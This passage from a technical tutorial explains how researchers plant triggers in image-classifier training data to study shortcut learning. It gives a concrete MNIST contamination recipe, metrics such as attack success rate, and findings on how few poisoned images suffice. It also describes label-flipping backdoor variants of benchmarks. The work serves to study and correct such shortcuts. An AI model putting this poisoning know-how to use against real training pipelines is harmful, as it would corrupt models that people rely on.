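A trigger placed in a corner usually avoids overlap but can be lost to cropping. Many training programs crop images at random to add variety. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 adds a border of four pixels and then cuts out a random 32-by-32 window. A three-by-three patch in the corner remains whole in only 25 of the 81 possible windows and disappears completely in 32 of them. With p at 25%, the whole patch would therefore appear on about 8% of the airplanes in any pass through the data. Anders and colleagues suspect that cropping is one reason why the small web address on ImageNet cartons had little effect. The simplest remedies are to paste the trigger after cropping or to keep it away from the edges. Random mirroring is less harmful,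 but it moves the trigger to the opposite side in some images and reverses any text.

### Setting p and q

The inserted triggers in the table have rates between 8% and 70%. A high p makes the network more likely to learn the trigger, but the contaminated class also needs enough untriggered images. One reason is that several methods compute a concept activation vector, a direction in a layer's activations that represents the trigger. Dreyer and colleagues obtain it by comparing triggered and untriggered training images of the contaminated class, which would be impossible at p = 100% because every image in the class would contain the trigger.

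With several triggers, p needs a precise definition. In the FunnyBirds set, 50% of the class 0 images contain at least one of the ten special objects, and some contain all ten. If each number from one to ten is equally likely, those images have 5.5 special objects on average, so any single object appears in only about 27.5% of the class. The extra objects could also have created a second, unintended trigger, because a network might have learned that cluttered pictures belong to class 0. According to the supplement to *Reactive Model Correction*, every image therefore has at least ten background objects, whether or not any of them are special.

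Setting q to zero is the usual choice and the easiest to interpret, but some removal methods give more weight to rare groups. At q = 0, the group of triggered images from other classes is empty, so these methods have no images in it to upweight. Experiments with them need a small positive q.

Marking an exact number of images is better than deciding each one by a random draw. In a class of 900 with p set to 50%, random draws typically miss the target by one or two percentage points, and more in smaller classes. The program should also save the list of marked images, because later tests need it as ground truth.

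### Copies, masks and splits

A solid trigger replaces the pixels beneath it, so nobody can recover the original from the marked image. Keeping an untouched copy of every image solves this and provides pairs that differ only in the trigger. Any change in the network's output within a pair must come from the trigger or from what it covers. The pairs also help compute and check concept activation vectors. For this purpose, the FunnyBirds researchers rendered 1,000 extra class 0 birds without special objects and another 1,000 with each of the ten objects.

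It is much easier to save the mask during pasting than to reconstruct it later. The mask has to go through the same resizing and cropping as the image. *Reactive Model Correction* had no such masks for the natural triggers in ISIC 2019, so it estimated them from heatmaps. Heatmaps that highlighted the wrong region were discarded by hand, and in the rest, the pixels above a threshold were kept as the mask.

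Pahde and colleagues use 80% of the images for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. For ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues use the official validation images as the test set and take their own validation images from the training data. Researchers should split the images before pasting in the trigger, so that validation and test images can exist in both a clean and a triggered version. A contaminated validation set, with the same p as in training, is also useful because it reproduces the situation of a developer who does not know about the trigger. Settings chosen on that set can differ from those chosen on the triggered version, so a published result should state which set the researchers used.

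A natural trigger can also appear in the clean test set, so images containing it may need to be removed. Linhardt and colleagues found and removed one test image of a mountain bike with the grey frame.

### Training and comparison networks

Researchers can start from random weights, as with FunnyBirds, or from a pretrained network. In the tench experiment, the downloaded networks had already trained on ImageNet without the added timestamps, so they could recognise a tench before they were trained on any timestamped images. This may be one reason why Dreyer and colleagues had to strengthen the effect.

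The length of training matters too. They trained VGG-16 for 13 passes through ImageNet, ResNet-18 for 8 and EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, for 5, because the networks responded to the timestamp at different speeds. Stopping too early or using a weak design can also leave a network that is poor at the actual task. The CIFAR-10 network of Anders and colleagues reached only 49.1% on unmarked validation images, whereas good networks exceed 95%. A shortcut in such a weak classifier may not behave like one in an accurate classifier.

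A comparison network has the same design, starting weights and training images, but without the trigger. Testing it on images with the trigger shows how many errors the trigger causes just by disturbing the picture. These errors can be substantial. In Colored MNIST, every network lost accuracy when all the test digits were coloured, including the network for digit 2, whose errors did not seem to concentrate on that digit.

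A clean network has never seen the trigger, so some of its errors on triggered images may come from unfamiliarity. Training another network with the trigger equally common in every class (p = q) controls for this. Anders and colleagues did so by colouring 20% of the images of each digit, which made the colour familiar but uninformative about the class. If a contaminated network makes many more errors than this one on triggered images, the association between trigger and class is the likely cause.

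### Relabelled images and adjusted rates

The tench data set contains mislabeled images as well as a contaminated class. In addition to marking half of the tench images, Dreyer and colleagues put the timestamp on 0.1% of the images from all classes and changed their labels to "tench". They train on about 1.14 million images, so this 0.1% is roughly 1,100 images. The tench class has about 1,150 training images after the split, and fewer than 600 of them have the timestamp. About two-thirds of the timestamped images therefore show something other than a tench, and around 75% of all images labeled "tench" have a timestamp.

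The relabelled images amount to a label-flipping backdoor. VGG-16 fell from 68.7% on clean test images to 43.5% on timestamped ones, and that drop cannot be attributed to p = 50% alone. The set is still suitable for testing whether a method can remove a strong shortcut. Measuring the effect of correct labels on their own would require retraining without the relabelled images.

FunnyBirds also has two easily confused versions. The version in the table has ten classes and correct labels, with 1,000 birds per class across training and validation. The other has two classes of 5,000 birds each, and 33% of the class 0 birds have a green box in the scene and are labeled class 1. This version is a label-flipping backdoor, so its results belong in a separate column.

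The different rates for the hidden message are a milder complication. Dreyer and colleagues put it in 8% of the melanoma images for VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0 and in 12.5% for ResNet-18, because networks differ in how readily they learn it. They also overwrote two binary digits for EfficientNet-B0 and three for the others. For the timestamp and the brightness, they used the same p for all three networks. Adjusting the rate makes sense for testing a removal method, since each network must first learn the shortcut, but it prevents a direct comparison of how susceptible the networks are. Triggered accuracy was 25 percentage points below clean accuracy for ResNet-18 and 41 points below for VGG-16, even though the message was in more of ResNet-18's melanoma images. With equal rates, the gap between the two networks would probably have been wider.

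### A complete recipe

The following version of the MNIST experiment should run on an ordinary laptop. It uses the network, training settings and p from Linhardt and colleagues, and adds the split, the exact pixels and the comparison networks.

1. Load the 60,000 training and 10,000 test images and scale the pixel values to between 0 and 1. Do not crop or mirror anything.
2. Move 500 randomly chosen images of each digit to a validation set. This leaves 55,000 training images, of which 5,351 are 8s.
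3. Choose 3,746 of these 8s at random and save their index numbers. The other 1,605 stay unmarked, so p is 70%, q is zero, and 6.8% of the training set has the trigger.
4. In a copy of the chosen images, set three pixels to 1: row 1, column 1; row 1, column 2; and row 2, column 1, counting from zero at the top left. Save these positions as the mask. Keep the labels and the original images unchanged.
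5. Make a clean and a fully triggered version of the validation set (5,000 images each) and of the test set (10,000 each). The test set has 974 8s and 9,026 other digits. For a contaminated validation set, mark 350 of its 500 8s.
6. Build a network with a convolutional layer of 8 filters (3 by 3 pixels), 2-by-2 max-pooling, a convolutional layer of 16 filters (5 by 5), 2-by-2 max-pooling again, a fully connected layer of 200 units and an output layer of 10. Use ReLU after every layer with weights except the last, and no padding.
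7. Train for five passes with the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.001, batches of 128 and binary cross-entropy on each of the ten outputs. This takes 2,150 steps.
8. Train the same network on the 55,000 untouched images, and again on a version in which 70% of every digit has the mark. Repeat all three with five random seeds, which gives 15 networks.

The mark has to stay in the top-left corner. Without padding, the second pooling layer receives a 9 by 9 grid and, in common software, drops the last row and column. The last two rows and columns of the image therefore have no influence on the output, so the network could miss a mark in the bottom-right corner entirely.

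The three kinds of network should be compared on the triggered validation set before any removal method is tested. If the contaminated networks do not assign clearly more of the other digits to class 8 than the other networks do, they have not learned a usable shortcut. A larger mark or a different digit may help, and the final write-up should mention the failed attempt.

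## Measuring how far a model relies on the trigger

The simplest measure is the accuracy gap. If A_clean is a network's accuracy on the clean test set and A_trig its accuracy on the triggered one, then

gap = A_clean − A_trig.

Anyone who can run the network can compute this gap, and each image serves as its own control. But the gap counts all new errors equally, whether or not the wrong prediction is the contaminated class.

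Papers also differ in which images they test. Linhardt and colleagues and Dreyer and colleagues add the trigger to every test image, while Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, add it only to images from outside the contaminated class. For features that cannot be pasted in, Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, select test images to vary how the feature correlates with the label. They trained a network to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on images where thick or thin handwriting agreed with the label 95% of the time. It scored 98.2% on held-out images with the same correlation, 86.4% on a balanced set and 79.3% on a set with the correlation reversed. Accuracy therefore fell by about 12 or 19 points, depending on the test set.

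The attack success rate counts only errors in the direction of the shortcut. If c is the contaminated class, x′ the triggered version of image x and f(x′) the network's answer, it is

the share of test images from other classes for which f(x′) = c.

The network may have assigned a few of these images to c even without the trigger. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore use only images that the network did not assign to c when clean. They treat a network as reliant on the trigger if more than 85% of those images switch to c, and as normal if fewer than 10% switch with each trigger they test. These cut-offs give two clearly different kinds of network but leave out weaker shortcuts in between. Both versions of the rate also miss any rise in the score for c that is too small to change the answer.

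### A ten-class example

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes. Clean accuracy is 98% and triggered accuracy is 68%, so the network classifies 980 clean images correctly but only 680 triggered ones. The trigger counts in favour of the contaminated class, so the network should still recognise all 100 of its images. That leaves 580 correct answers among the other 900 images, compared with 882 before if the original errors were evenly spread. The network has lost 302 of the 900, or about 34%. In general,

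captured share ≈ (A_clean − A_trig) / (1 − π),

where π is the contaminated class's share of the test set. The formula assumes that all the lost images went to the contaminated class. A confusion matrix, which counts the network's answers for each true class, shows whether they did.

Suppose the network relies on the trigger completely and assigns every triggered image to the contaminated class. It still classifies the 100 images from that class correctly, so triggered accuracy is 10% and the gap is 88 points, even though the attack success rate is 100%. Triggered accuracy can fall much below 10% only if the network also stops recognising the contaminated class, which would suggest the trigger covers the object or disrupts the image in some other way.

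The floor is 50% with two equally large classes and 0.1% with 1,000, so accuracy gaps from tasks with different numbers of classes are not directly comparable. Yang and colleagues leave the contaminated class out of the test, which makes the floor zero. Doing the same in the example would lower the network's triggered accuracy from 68% to 64%.

### Changes in probability

Yang and colleagues also measure changes that do not alter the answer. Let f_c(x) be the probability that the network gives to the contaminated class. Their spurious score is

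the share of test images for which f_c(x′) − f_c(x) > ε,

with ε set to 1 divided by the number of classes. (Adebayo and colleagues use the same name for their version of the attack success rate.) The threshold keeps numerical noise out of the count, and Yang and colleagues report that other thresholds led to similar conclusions. The score is sensitive enough to register a handful of triggered training images, as the next section describes.

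With ten classes, an image counts if its probability rises from 1% to 15%, although the network's answer probably stays the same. A network can therefore have a high spurious score and a low attack success rate. Images that already have a probability of 95% cannot rise by ten points, so if the test includes the contaminated class, even a network that relies totally on the trigger scores only about 90%. The threshold is also very strict with few classes and very lenient with many. With two classes, a rise from 30% to 70% reverses the answer but does not count, while with 1,000 classes a rise of 0.2 percentage points counts.

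### Accuracy by group

If A_g is the accuracy in group g and there are G groups, then

average group accuracy = (1/G) Σ A_g, and worst group accuracy = min A_g.

One of Delzer and Bender's data set designs shows why average and worst group accuracy differ from ordinary accuracy. It has two equally large classes, with the confounding feature on 50% of class A images and 2% of class B images. On data with the same proportions, a network that assigns every image with the feature to class A and makes no other mistakes would be wrong only about the class B images with the feature, which make up 1% of the total. Its ordinary accuracy would be 99%, its average group accuracy 75% and its worst group accuracy zero.

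When every test image exists in a clean and a triggered version and the classes are equally large, average group accuracy is the mean of clean and triggered accuracy. In the ten-class example it is 83%. Worst group accuracy also depends on how the errors are distributed across classes. If the 302 lost images are spread evenly, accuracy with the trigger is about 64% in each of the nine other classes, but if they include every image from three classes, the worst group accuracy is zero.

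Small groups easily distort the minimum accuracy. Delzer and Bender's validation sets contain only two images from the rarest group, so accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even for the 165 blond men in one of their test sets, accuracy has a standard error of up to four percentage points. A low minimum may also just reflect a difficult class, so it should be compared with accuracy on the same class without the trigger.

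### Attribution and sensitivity

Attribution methods give each pixel a score for its contribution to the network's output. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, starts with the output score and works backwards. At each layer it divides a neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed, until it reaches the pixels. The result is usually drawn as a heatmap. With R_i as the score of pixel i, and M_i equal to 1 inside the trigger and 0 elsewhere, Dreyer and colleagues compute the share of attribution on the trigger as

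Σ |R_i| M_i / Σ |R_i|.

The absolute values hide whether the trigger counted for or against the class. The trigger's share of the attribution also needs to be compared with its area, since a mark covering 5% of the image would receive 5% of an evenly spread attribution. For a trigger that covers the whole image, the share is always 100%, so it is useless.

TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, looks at a layer inside the network. Let a be the layer's activations for an image, h the concept activation vector for the trigger, and f_c(a) the class score that the rest of the network computes from a. Then

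TCAV = the share of triggered images for which ∇f_c(a) · h > 0.

The product is positive when a small step in the trigger's direction raises the class score. Dreyer and colleagues expect a value near 0.5 from a network insensitive to the trigger, near 1 when the trigger consistently raises the score, and near 0 when it consistently lowers it.

TCAV records only the sign of the sensitivity, ∇f_c(a) · h, so a tiny positive effect on every image gives 1, while large effects that are positive on half the images and negative on the other half give 0.5. In one skin-lesion experiment, a correction reduced ResNet-18's mean absolute sensitivity by 78%, but TCAV fell only from 1.00 to 0.98. Reporting the mean absolute sensitivity as well solves this problem, though that measure depends on the scale of the activations and is hard to compare between networks. Both measures require h to point in the right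 direction, and both describe only the effect of a small step, whereas a real trigger may move the activations a long way.

### The share of the gap recovered

To judge a correction, one can ask how much of the lost accuracy it restores. If A_corr is the corrected network's accuracy on the triggered test set, then

share recovered = (A_corr − A_trig) / (A_clean − A_trig),

where A_clean and A_trig belong to the uncorrected network. A correction that raised triggered accuracy from 68% to 92% in the ten-class example would recover 24 of 30 points, or 80%. A negative value means that the correction made matters worse.

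The table shows this measure for the ImageNet timestamp experiment of Dreyer and colleagues. RRR penalises sensitivity to pixels under the mask. P-ClArC removes the trigger's direction from the activations, and A-ClArC adds it to the activations of all images during further training so that the network learns to ignore it.

| Network and correction | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy | Gap recovered | Attribution on trigger | TCAV |
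|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, none | 68.7% | 43.5% | – | 19.6% | 0.63 |
| VGG-16, RRR | 68.6% | 49.6% | 24% | 6.8% | 0.55 |
| VGG-16, P-ClArC | 68.3% | 62.6% | 76% | 15.9% | 0.37 |
| EfficientNet-B0, none | 73.9% | 53.2% | – | 18.6% | 0.99 |
| EfficientNet-B0, RRR | 73.9% | 59.1% | 29% | 13.2% | 0.66 |
| EfficientNet-B0, A-ClArC | 71.4% | 69.9% | 81% | 18.9% | 0.90 |

The measures give considerably different results. On VGG-16, RRR cut the attribution on the timestamp by two-thirds but recovered only a quarter of the gap. A-ClArC recovered most of the gap on EfficientNet-B0, although the attribution hardly changed. Choosing a correction by its heatmaps or TCAV score could easily lead to the wrong choice, so triggered accuracy should be the main measure.

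Clean accuracy is only an approximate ceiling for triggered accuracy, because a trigger also disturbs networks that have no shortcut. If a network trained on clean data scored 95% on the triggered images in the ten-class example, that would be a more realistic ceiling, and the same correction would recover 24 of 27 points, or 89%.

The correction can also change clean accuracy. Dreyer and colleagues expect accuracy to fall when the trigger's direction overlaps with useful features, but note that it could rise if the network finds other features to use. Müller and colleagues found a trade-off with a method that makes the features for digit and handwriting style statistically independent. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 93.5% on images with the training correlation, but rose from 79.3% to 94.2% on images with the correlation reversed.

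The share of the gap that a correction recovers does not show whether clean accuracy fell. On hand X-rays, one correction by Dreyer and colleagues recovered 97% of ResNet-18's gap but lowered clean accuracy from 75.1% to 71.1%. Triggered accuracy after the correction was 74.2%, higher than the corrected network's clean accuracy. Reports should therefore give both accuracies alongside the share. When the original gap is two or three points, the share is too unstable to be useful, because a one-point difference between training runs can change it by a third or more.

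### Controls

Four controls help to separate the shortcut from other causes of error.

The tester replaces the trigger with an unrelated patch of the same size but a different colour and pattern. If the contaminated network loses as much accuracy as it does with the trigger, it is not responding to that particular mark. It may have learned that anything in the corner indicates the class, or the patch may interfere with its predictions.

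A network trained on clean data shows how much the trigger affects predictions without contamination. Yang and colleagues found that networks trained without any triggered images already lost accuracy when the test images had the pattern, especially when it was strong noise across the whole picture. Ordinary networks can also associate a trigger with particular classes. Dreyer and colleagues report that adding a timestamp raised the scores that ordinary ImageNet networks gave to classes such as "web site", "scoreboard" and "digital clock". Subtracting the clean network's attack success rate from the contaminated network's leaves the part that contamination probably caused.

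Measuring reliance on a trigger takes several training runs with different random seeds, because networks trained on the same data can differ in how strongly they learn it. Yang and colleagues train five networks per setting and report the mean and standard error. For natural features such as autumn scenery, they use a t-test to compare runs with and without the contaminated images. A standard error from a single network doesn't capture the variation between runs. Dreyer and colleagues give an error of about 0.9 points for skin-lesion accuracy, which a test set of some 2,500 images would produce by chance alone, so it probably doesn't include that variation.

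The trigger should not cover the object. In MNIST, a program can check for overlap by counting the test images that have ink under the trigger. Yang and colleagues deliberately tested a pattern that resembles the digit 1 and lies over the other digits. Errors under such a pattern are hard to interpret. If no object masks are available, a large drop in the clean network's accuracy when the trigger is added may mean that the trigger covers the object.

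### When a heatmap looks right

A heatmap explains one output for one image. If the image has no trigger, the map can't highlight it, and may correctly show the network using the object even if the network has a strong shortcut. Linhardt and colleagues identify this risk for users who have only clean images. Even when some images have the trigger, a user who looks at only a few examples may miss them.

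A heatmap's location can also mislead when the trigger is a colour cast or a change in brightness, because these cover the object itself. A heatmap centred on a skin lesion does not show whether the network used the lesion's shape or its tint. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) cites earlier evidence of a more basic flaw in some methods, whose saliency maps can look much the same after the network's weights are replaced with random ones. Such maps may follow the edges in the picture more than anything the network has learned.

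Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help people find a trigger they do not know about. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dog breeds, and contaminated one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They compared explanations from networks that relied on the trigger with explanations from normal networks. The explanations came from four heatmap methods, TCAV, and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction.

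They compared heatmaps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. For the tag on hand X-rays, they found:

- **Known trigger:** on tagged images, heatmaps from the contaminated network had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag.
- **False alarms:** heatmaps from the normal network, which ignored the tag, still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 with that ideal map.
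- **Unknown trigger:** on untagged images, the similarity between the two networks' heatmaps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth.

The heatmaps were therefore reasonably good at confirming a visible trigger that the user already suspected, but they also highlighted the tag when the network did not use it. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot reliably reveal an unknown trigger. The low similarities on untagged images complicate this conclusion, since they mean that most of the heatmaps differed between the two networks. But heatmaps from two normal networks might differ just as much, and a user with only one network could not make the comparison.

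Their study with 200 participants provides more direct evidence. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the classifier relied on a trigger and nobody had warned participants about it, the median rating was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with predictions alone. The explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among participants who had been told about possible triggers, only those using TCAV clearly rejected it, with a median of 2.

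Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain information that people cannot see. For each trigger, they trained 100 contaminated and 100 clean networks on images of simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell which kind of network an explanation came from, and tested it on new networks. When the trigger was a small square in the corner, the classifier was 80% accurate with heatmaps and 89% accurate with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. Even on images of the contaminated class without the square, it reached 84% and 94%, respectively.

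This supports the idea that a shortcut leaves traces even in explanations of clean images. However, the classifier had learned from many networks contaminated with the same trigger, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could detect a new trigger in a single network.

Later methods try to make the evidence easier to use. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticises judging heatmaps one image at a time. It divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and uses permutation tests to compare the rankings of three networks across a whole data set. Bacha and George trace a prediction back to regions of particular training images. They measure how closely the loss gradient of a training image matches that of the test image, then find the training pixels that most affect the match. They report that this exposed patch shortcuts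 that ordinary attribution missed. *H-Sets* (2026), which attributes predictions to groups of interacting pixels, correctly highlighted a decoy patch in a version of MNIST, but the patch's location was already known. None of these results overturns the main finding of the user study, and a clean-looking heatmap is still weak evidence that a network has no shortcut.

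## How the contamination rate relates to the strength of the shortcut

A higher contamination rate usually produces a stronger shortcut, but the shortcut's strength does not closely follow the rate. Some networks respond to a trigger that appeared on three training images, while others barely respond to one that appeared on more than a thousand. Working out what an ideal classifier would do helps show how much of this variation the rate can explain.

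### What the rate implies for an ideal classifier

This illustrative calculation assumes that trigger and content are independent within each class, so that a marked 8 looks like any other 8 apart from the mark. Pasting the trigger onto randomly chosen images guarantees this independence, but natural triggers often violate it. For example, the benign lesions beside coloured patches were probably easier to recognise than other benign lesions.

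Under this assumption, a classifier can judge the content first and then adjust for the trigger. The adjustment is simplest in log-odds, where a probability P becomes ln(P/(1 − P)). By Bayes' rule, a visible trigger adds

ln(p/q)

to the log-odds of the contaminated class, and a missing trigger adds

ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The table gives both values for q = 0.1%. The last column shows the probability of the contaminated class once the trigger is visible, for an image whose content alone gives that class a probability of 0.1%.

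| p | Trigger present | Trigger absent | Probability with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +2.3 | −0.01 | 1% |
| 10% | +4.6 | −0.1 | 9% |
| 50% | +6.2 | −0.7 | 33% |
| 90% | +6.8 | −2.3 | 47% |
| 98% | +6.9 | −3.9 | 50% |

The effect of a visible trigger levels off early. It reaches two-thirds of its full strength at p = 10%, and raising p from 50% to 98% adds only 0.7. A missing trigger has little effect until p is high, when it counts heavily against the class. For example, if the content of an unmarked image of the contaminated class gives the right answer a probability of 90%, the missing trigger lowers this to 82% at p = 50% and to 15% at p = 98%. Near full contamination, the classifier therefore makes a second kind of error by rejecting unmarked members of the class. This error shows up as low accuracy on the contaminated class in the clean test set, but not in a triggered test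 set, where every image carries the trigger.

Reducing q, the trigger rate in other classes, by a factor of ten adds 2.3 to the pull, as much as raising p by a factor of ten. When q is zero, the formula gives an infinite pull, which no finite training set can justify. A common remedy is to add half an image to each count. If k airplanes and no other images carry the trigger, the odds that a triggered image shows an airplane are then 2k + 1 to 1, before considering its content. One triggered image gives odds of 3 to 1, ten give 21 to 1, and the 1,250 images in the CIFAR-10 experiment give 2,501 to 1. With q at zero, the pull therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of triggered images.

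The log-odds describe how informative the trigger is on a single image. Training also depends on how many images the trigger helps to classify. In a balanced two-class task with q at zero, the rule "trigger means class A, no trigger means class B" is right on a share p of class A and on all of class B, so its accuracy is

(1 + p)/2.

With two equally large classes, the trigger alone can give an accuracy of at most (1 + p)/2, where p is the contamination rate. That is 55% at p = 10%, 75% at 50% and 99% at 98%. With K equally large classes, the limit is (1 + p)/K, which is only 20% for ten classes even at full contamination. This accuracy rises linearly with p, unlike the trigger's influence on the prediction for a single image. As p increases, a network can therefore keep gaining more from the trigger in training, even at rates well above the point where the trigger's value as evidence levels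 off.

### Adding a core feature

Networks fit a function to the training images instead of applying Bayes' rule. Yang and colleagues solved a very simple case of this exactly. Their model has two classes of equal size, a core feature that takes opposite values in the two classes, and a trigger that appears in a share p of class A. Both the core feature and the trigger are noisy. Linear regression fits a score with a target of +1 for class A and −1 for class B.

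Let C and S be the strengths of the core feature and the trigger, and let u and v be the variances of their noise. For small p, adding the trigger to an image raises its score by about

(p/2) × (S²/v) × u/(u + C²).

(Yang and colleagues print S² instead of C² in the last factor, but their equations give C².) The middle factor is large when the trigger is strong and looks nearly the same every time. The last factor is close to zero when the core feature is clean, because the content fits the labels well and leaves little error for the trigger to reduce.

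Yang and colleagues describe the steep rise near p = 0 as a phase transition, although the score climbs steeply in a straight line and then bends rather than literally jumping. How the score changes at higher p depends on the core feature. The next table shows the average scores of class B images with the trigger added, calculated by solving their equations with the invented values C = 1, S² = 5 and v = 0.1. It compares a clear core feature (u = 0.5), which could classify about 92% of images correctly by itself, with a noisy one (u = 2), which could classify about 76%.

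| p | Clear core feature | Noisy core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| 1% | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| 10% | −0.42 | +0.15 |
| 50% | −0.21 | +0.41 |
| 90% | +0.30 | +0.72 |

A positive score means that the classifier assigns the image to class A. The average class B image is assigned to class A once the contamination rate reaches about 4% with the noisy core feature, or about 74% with the clear one. The trigger is identical in both cases, so a threshold measured on one task may be wrong by more than a factor of ten on another. The linear analysis by Yang and colleagues gives a reason to expect large differences between experiments, although they do not claim that it carries over to neural networks.

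### How few images are enough

Yang and colleagues also ran one of the most detailed sweeps with plain triggers and correct labels. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a similar collection of clothing pictures) and CIFAR-10. In each collection, they added a fixed pattern to images of one class only, varying the number of images from 1 to 5,000, or to 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The first two collections have about 6,000 images per class and the third has 5,000, so p ranged from about 0.02% to more than 80% across the three.

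The patterns included three small marks of increasing strength and three versions of random noise spread over the whole picture. Each version used the same noise values for every triggered image. Yang and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and ResNet20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10.

With the strongest noise, the spurious score rose clearly when the number of triggered images went from zero to three (about 0.05% of a class). This happened on all three datasets and for both target classes tested. The small marks generally had lower scores. Clean accuracy hardly changed with the contamination rate, staying between 97.6% and 98.3% across all the MNIST networks.

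The spurious score also counts images that keep their original answer, whereas accuracy on triggered images changes only when answers change. That accuracy started to fall further at about 10 to 100 triggered training images, or roughly 0.2% to 2% of the class and 0.02% to 0.2% of the training set. (The paper gives 0.001% to 0.01% for the share of the training set, which does not match its own counts.) One to three images can therefore have a measurable effect, but changing many predictions takes more.

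An ideal classifier should not be this sensitive to single images, because one triggered airplane gives odds of only 3 to 1, which should not outweigh clear content. But training does not distinguish a repeated image from a new one. The network makes several passes through the data, 70 in this case, and each pass can raise the weights on the pattern further as long as some error remains on that image. Yang and colleagues visualised the effect in a network trained on MNIST with a corner mark. The first-layer weights from the corner pixels were small without triggered images and became larger with 10, 100 and 2,000 of them.

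Natural features can also affect a classifier when only a few training images contain them. Yang and colleagues tested this with NICO++, a collection of photographs labeled by object, such as airplane, and context, such as autumn. They removed all training images with one context, then added back a few that showed a single class. After training, they counted how many other objects in that context the network assigned to that class. Adding ten images produced a statistically significant increase in five of nine combinations of class and context. With 60 classes and about 39,000 training images, ten images are very roughly 1.5% of an average class. In additional tests with dim light and grass, adding 100 images produced a significant increase in every case. Even a statistically significant increase can involve few misclassified images.

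An earlier reported case involved a face classifier whose training data included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier gave the label "Tony Blair" a higher probability on any picture with a pink background.

### Equal rates, unequal results

The Colored MNIST results appear to show the opposite. At p = 20%, Anders and colleagues trained each network on about 1,200 coloured images of its contaminated digit, hundreds of times more than the three that were enough for strong noise. All ten networks had the same p and a q of zero, so the log-odds formula predicts the same pull for each.

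The shortcut was nevertheless strong for some digits and almost absent for 2 and 4. All the networks scored 98% to 99% on clean validation images. When every validation image had the trigger colour, accuracy fell below 30% for the networks with contaminated digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9. The network for digit 8 also mistook many coloured images for 8s. The network for digit 1 made comparatively few such errors, although its heatmaps clearly separated coloured from white 1s. It had apparently learned to detect the colour without relying on it much to classify images.

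Each digit also had its own colour, which may explain part of the difference. White digits are bright in all three colour channels, and colouring a digit darkens some of those channels, so different colours change the image by different amounts. Chance may also contribute, since Anders and colleagues report only one network per digit. At p = 20%, the shortcuts in this experiment ranged from almost none to severe.

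Even at equal contamination rates, the harm depends on the kind of trigger. In the comparison by Linhardt and colleagues described earlier, the corner mark and the removal of the digit's lower part did more harm than blurring or a colour shift. The result for removal is ambiguous because any network would find a 3 without its lower half harder to recognise, so some of the loss would occur without a shortcut. The corner mark is more convincing evidence of a shortcut because it covers almost nothing.

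Linhardt and colleagues then looked for a reason inside the network. For 100 images of the digit 8, they compared the activations in each layer before and after the change. If d is the list of differences, they computed

‖d‖₂ / ‖d‖₁,

the square root of the sum of squares divided by the sum of absolute values. The ratio equals 1 when only one unit changes and becomes smaller as the change spreads over more units. It was highest for the corner mark. The network seems to have represented the mark with a few units, and later layers can easily connect a few units to one class.

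### Half the class or nearly all of it

The log-odds formula also predicts that raising p from 50% to 98% should barely strengthen the effect of a visible trigger but should make the absence of the trigger count much more. Two data set layouts by Delzer and Bender, each with two equally large classes, come close to testing this. In the symmetric layout, the trigger is on 98% of the images in one class and 2% of those in the other. In the asymmetric layout, it is on 50% of one class and 2% of the other.

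| Layout | p | q | Trigger present | Trigger absent | Accuracy of the trigger alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 98% | 2% | +3.9 | −3.9 | 98% |
| Asymmetric | 50% | 2% | +3.2 | −0.7 | 74% |

If networks followed the formula, accuracy on triggered images from the other class would be almost as low in the asymmetric layout as in the symmetric one, but accuracy on untriggered images from the contaminated class would be much higher. Switching to the asymmetric layout should therefore raise average group accuracy considerably and worst group accuracy only a little.

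Delzer and Bender built both layouts for four tasks:

- **Squares:** the network judges whether a small red square is dark or bright, and the trigger is the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling:** the network judges whether a person in a CelebA photograph is smiling, and the trigger is the opacity of an added watermark.
- **Blond:** the network recognises blond hair in CelebA, and the trigger is the person's gender.
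- **Camelyon17:** the network detects breast cancer metastases in microscope images, and the trigger is the colour cast that distinguishes two hospitals.

Each training set had only 800 images, with eight in each rare group. Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 from random weights on each set, for up to 300 passes, and kept the version with the highest ordinary validation accuracy. These are the test results before any correction:

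| Task | Average group accuracy, p = 98% | Average group accuracy, p = 50% | Worst group accuracy, p = 98% | Worst group accuracy, p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 68.1% | 1.8% | 12.0% |
| Smiling | 51.3% | 59.4% | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Blond | 72.7% | 76.2% | 38.2% | 40.6% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 75.4% | 9.2% | 42.1% |

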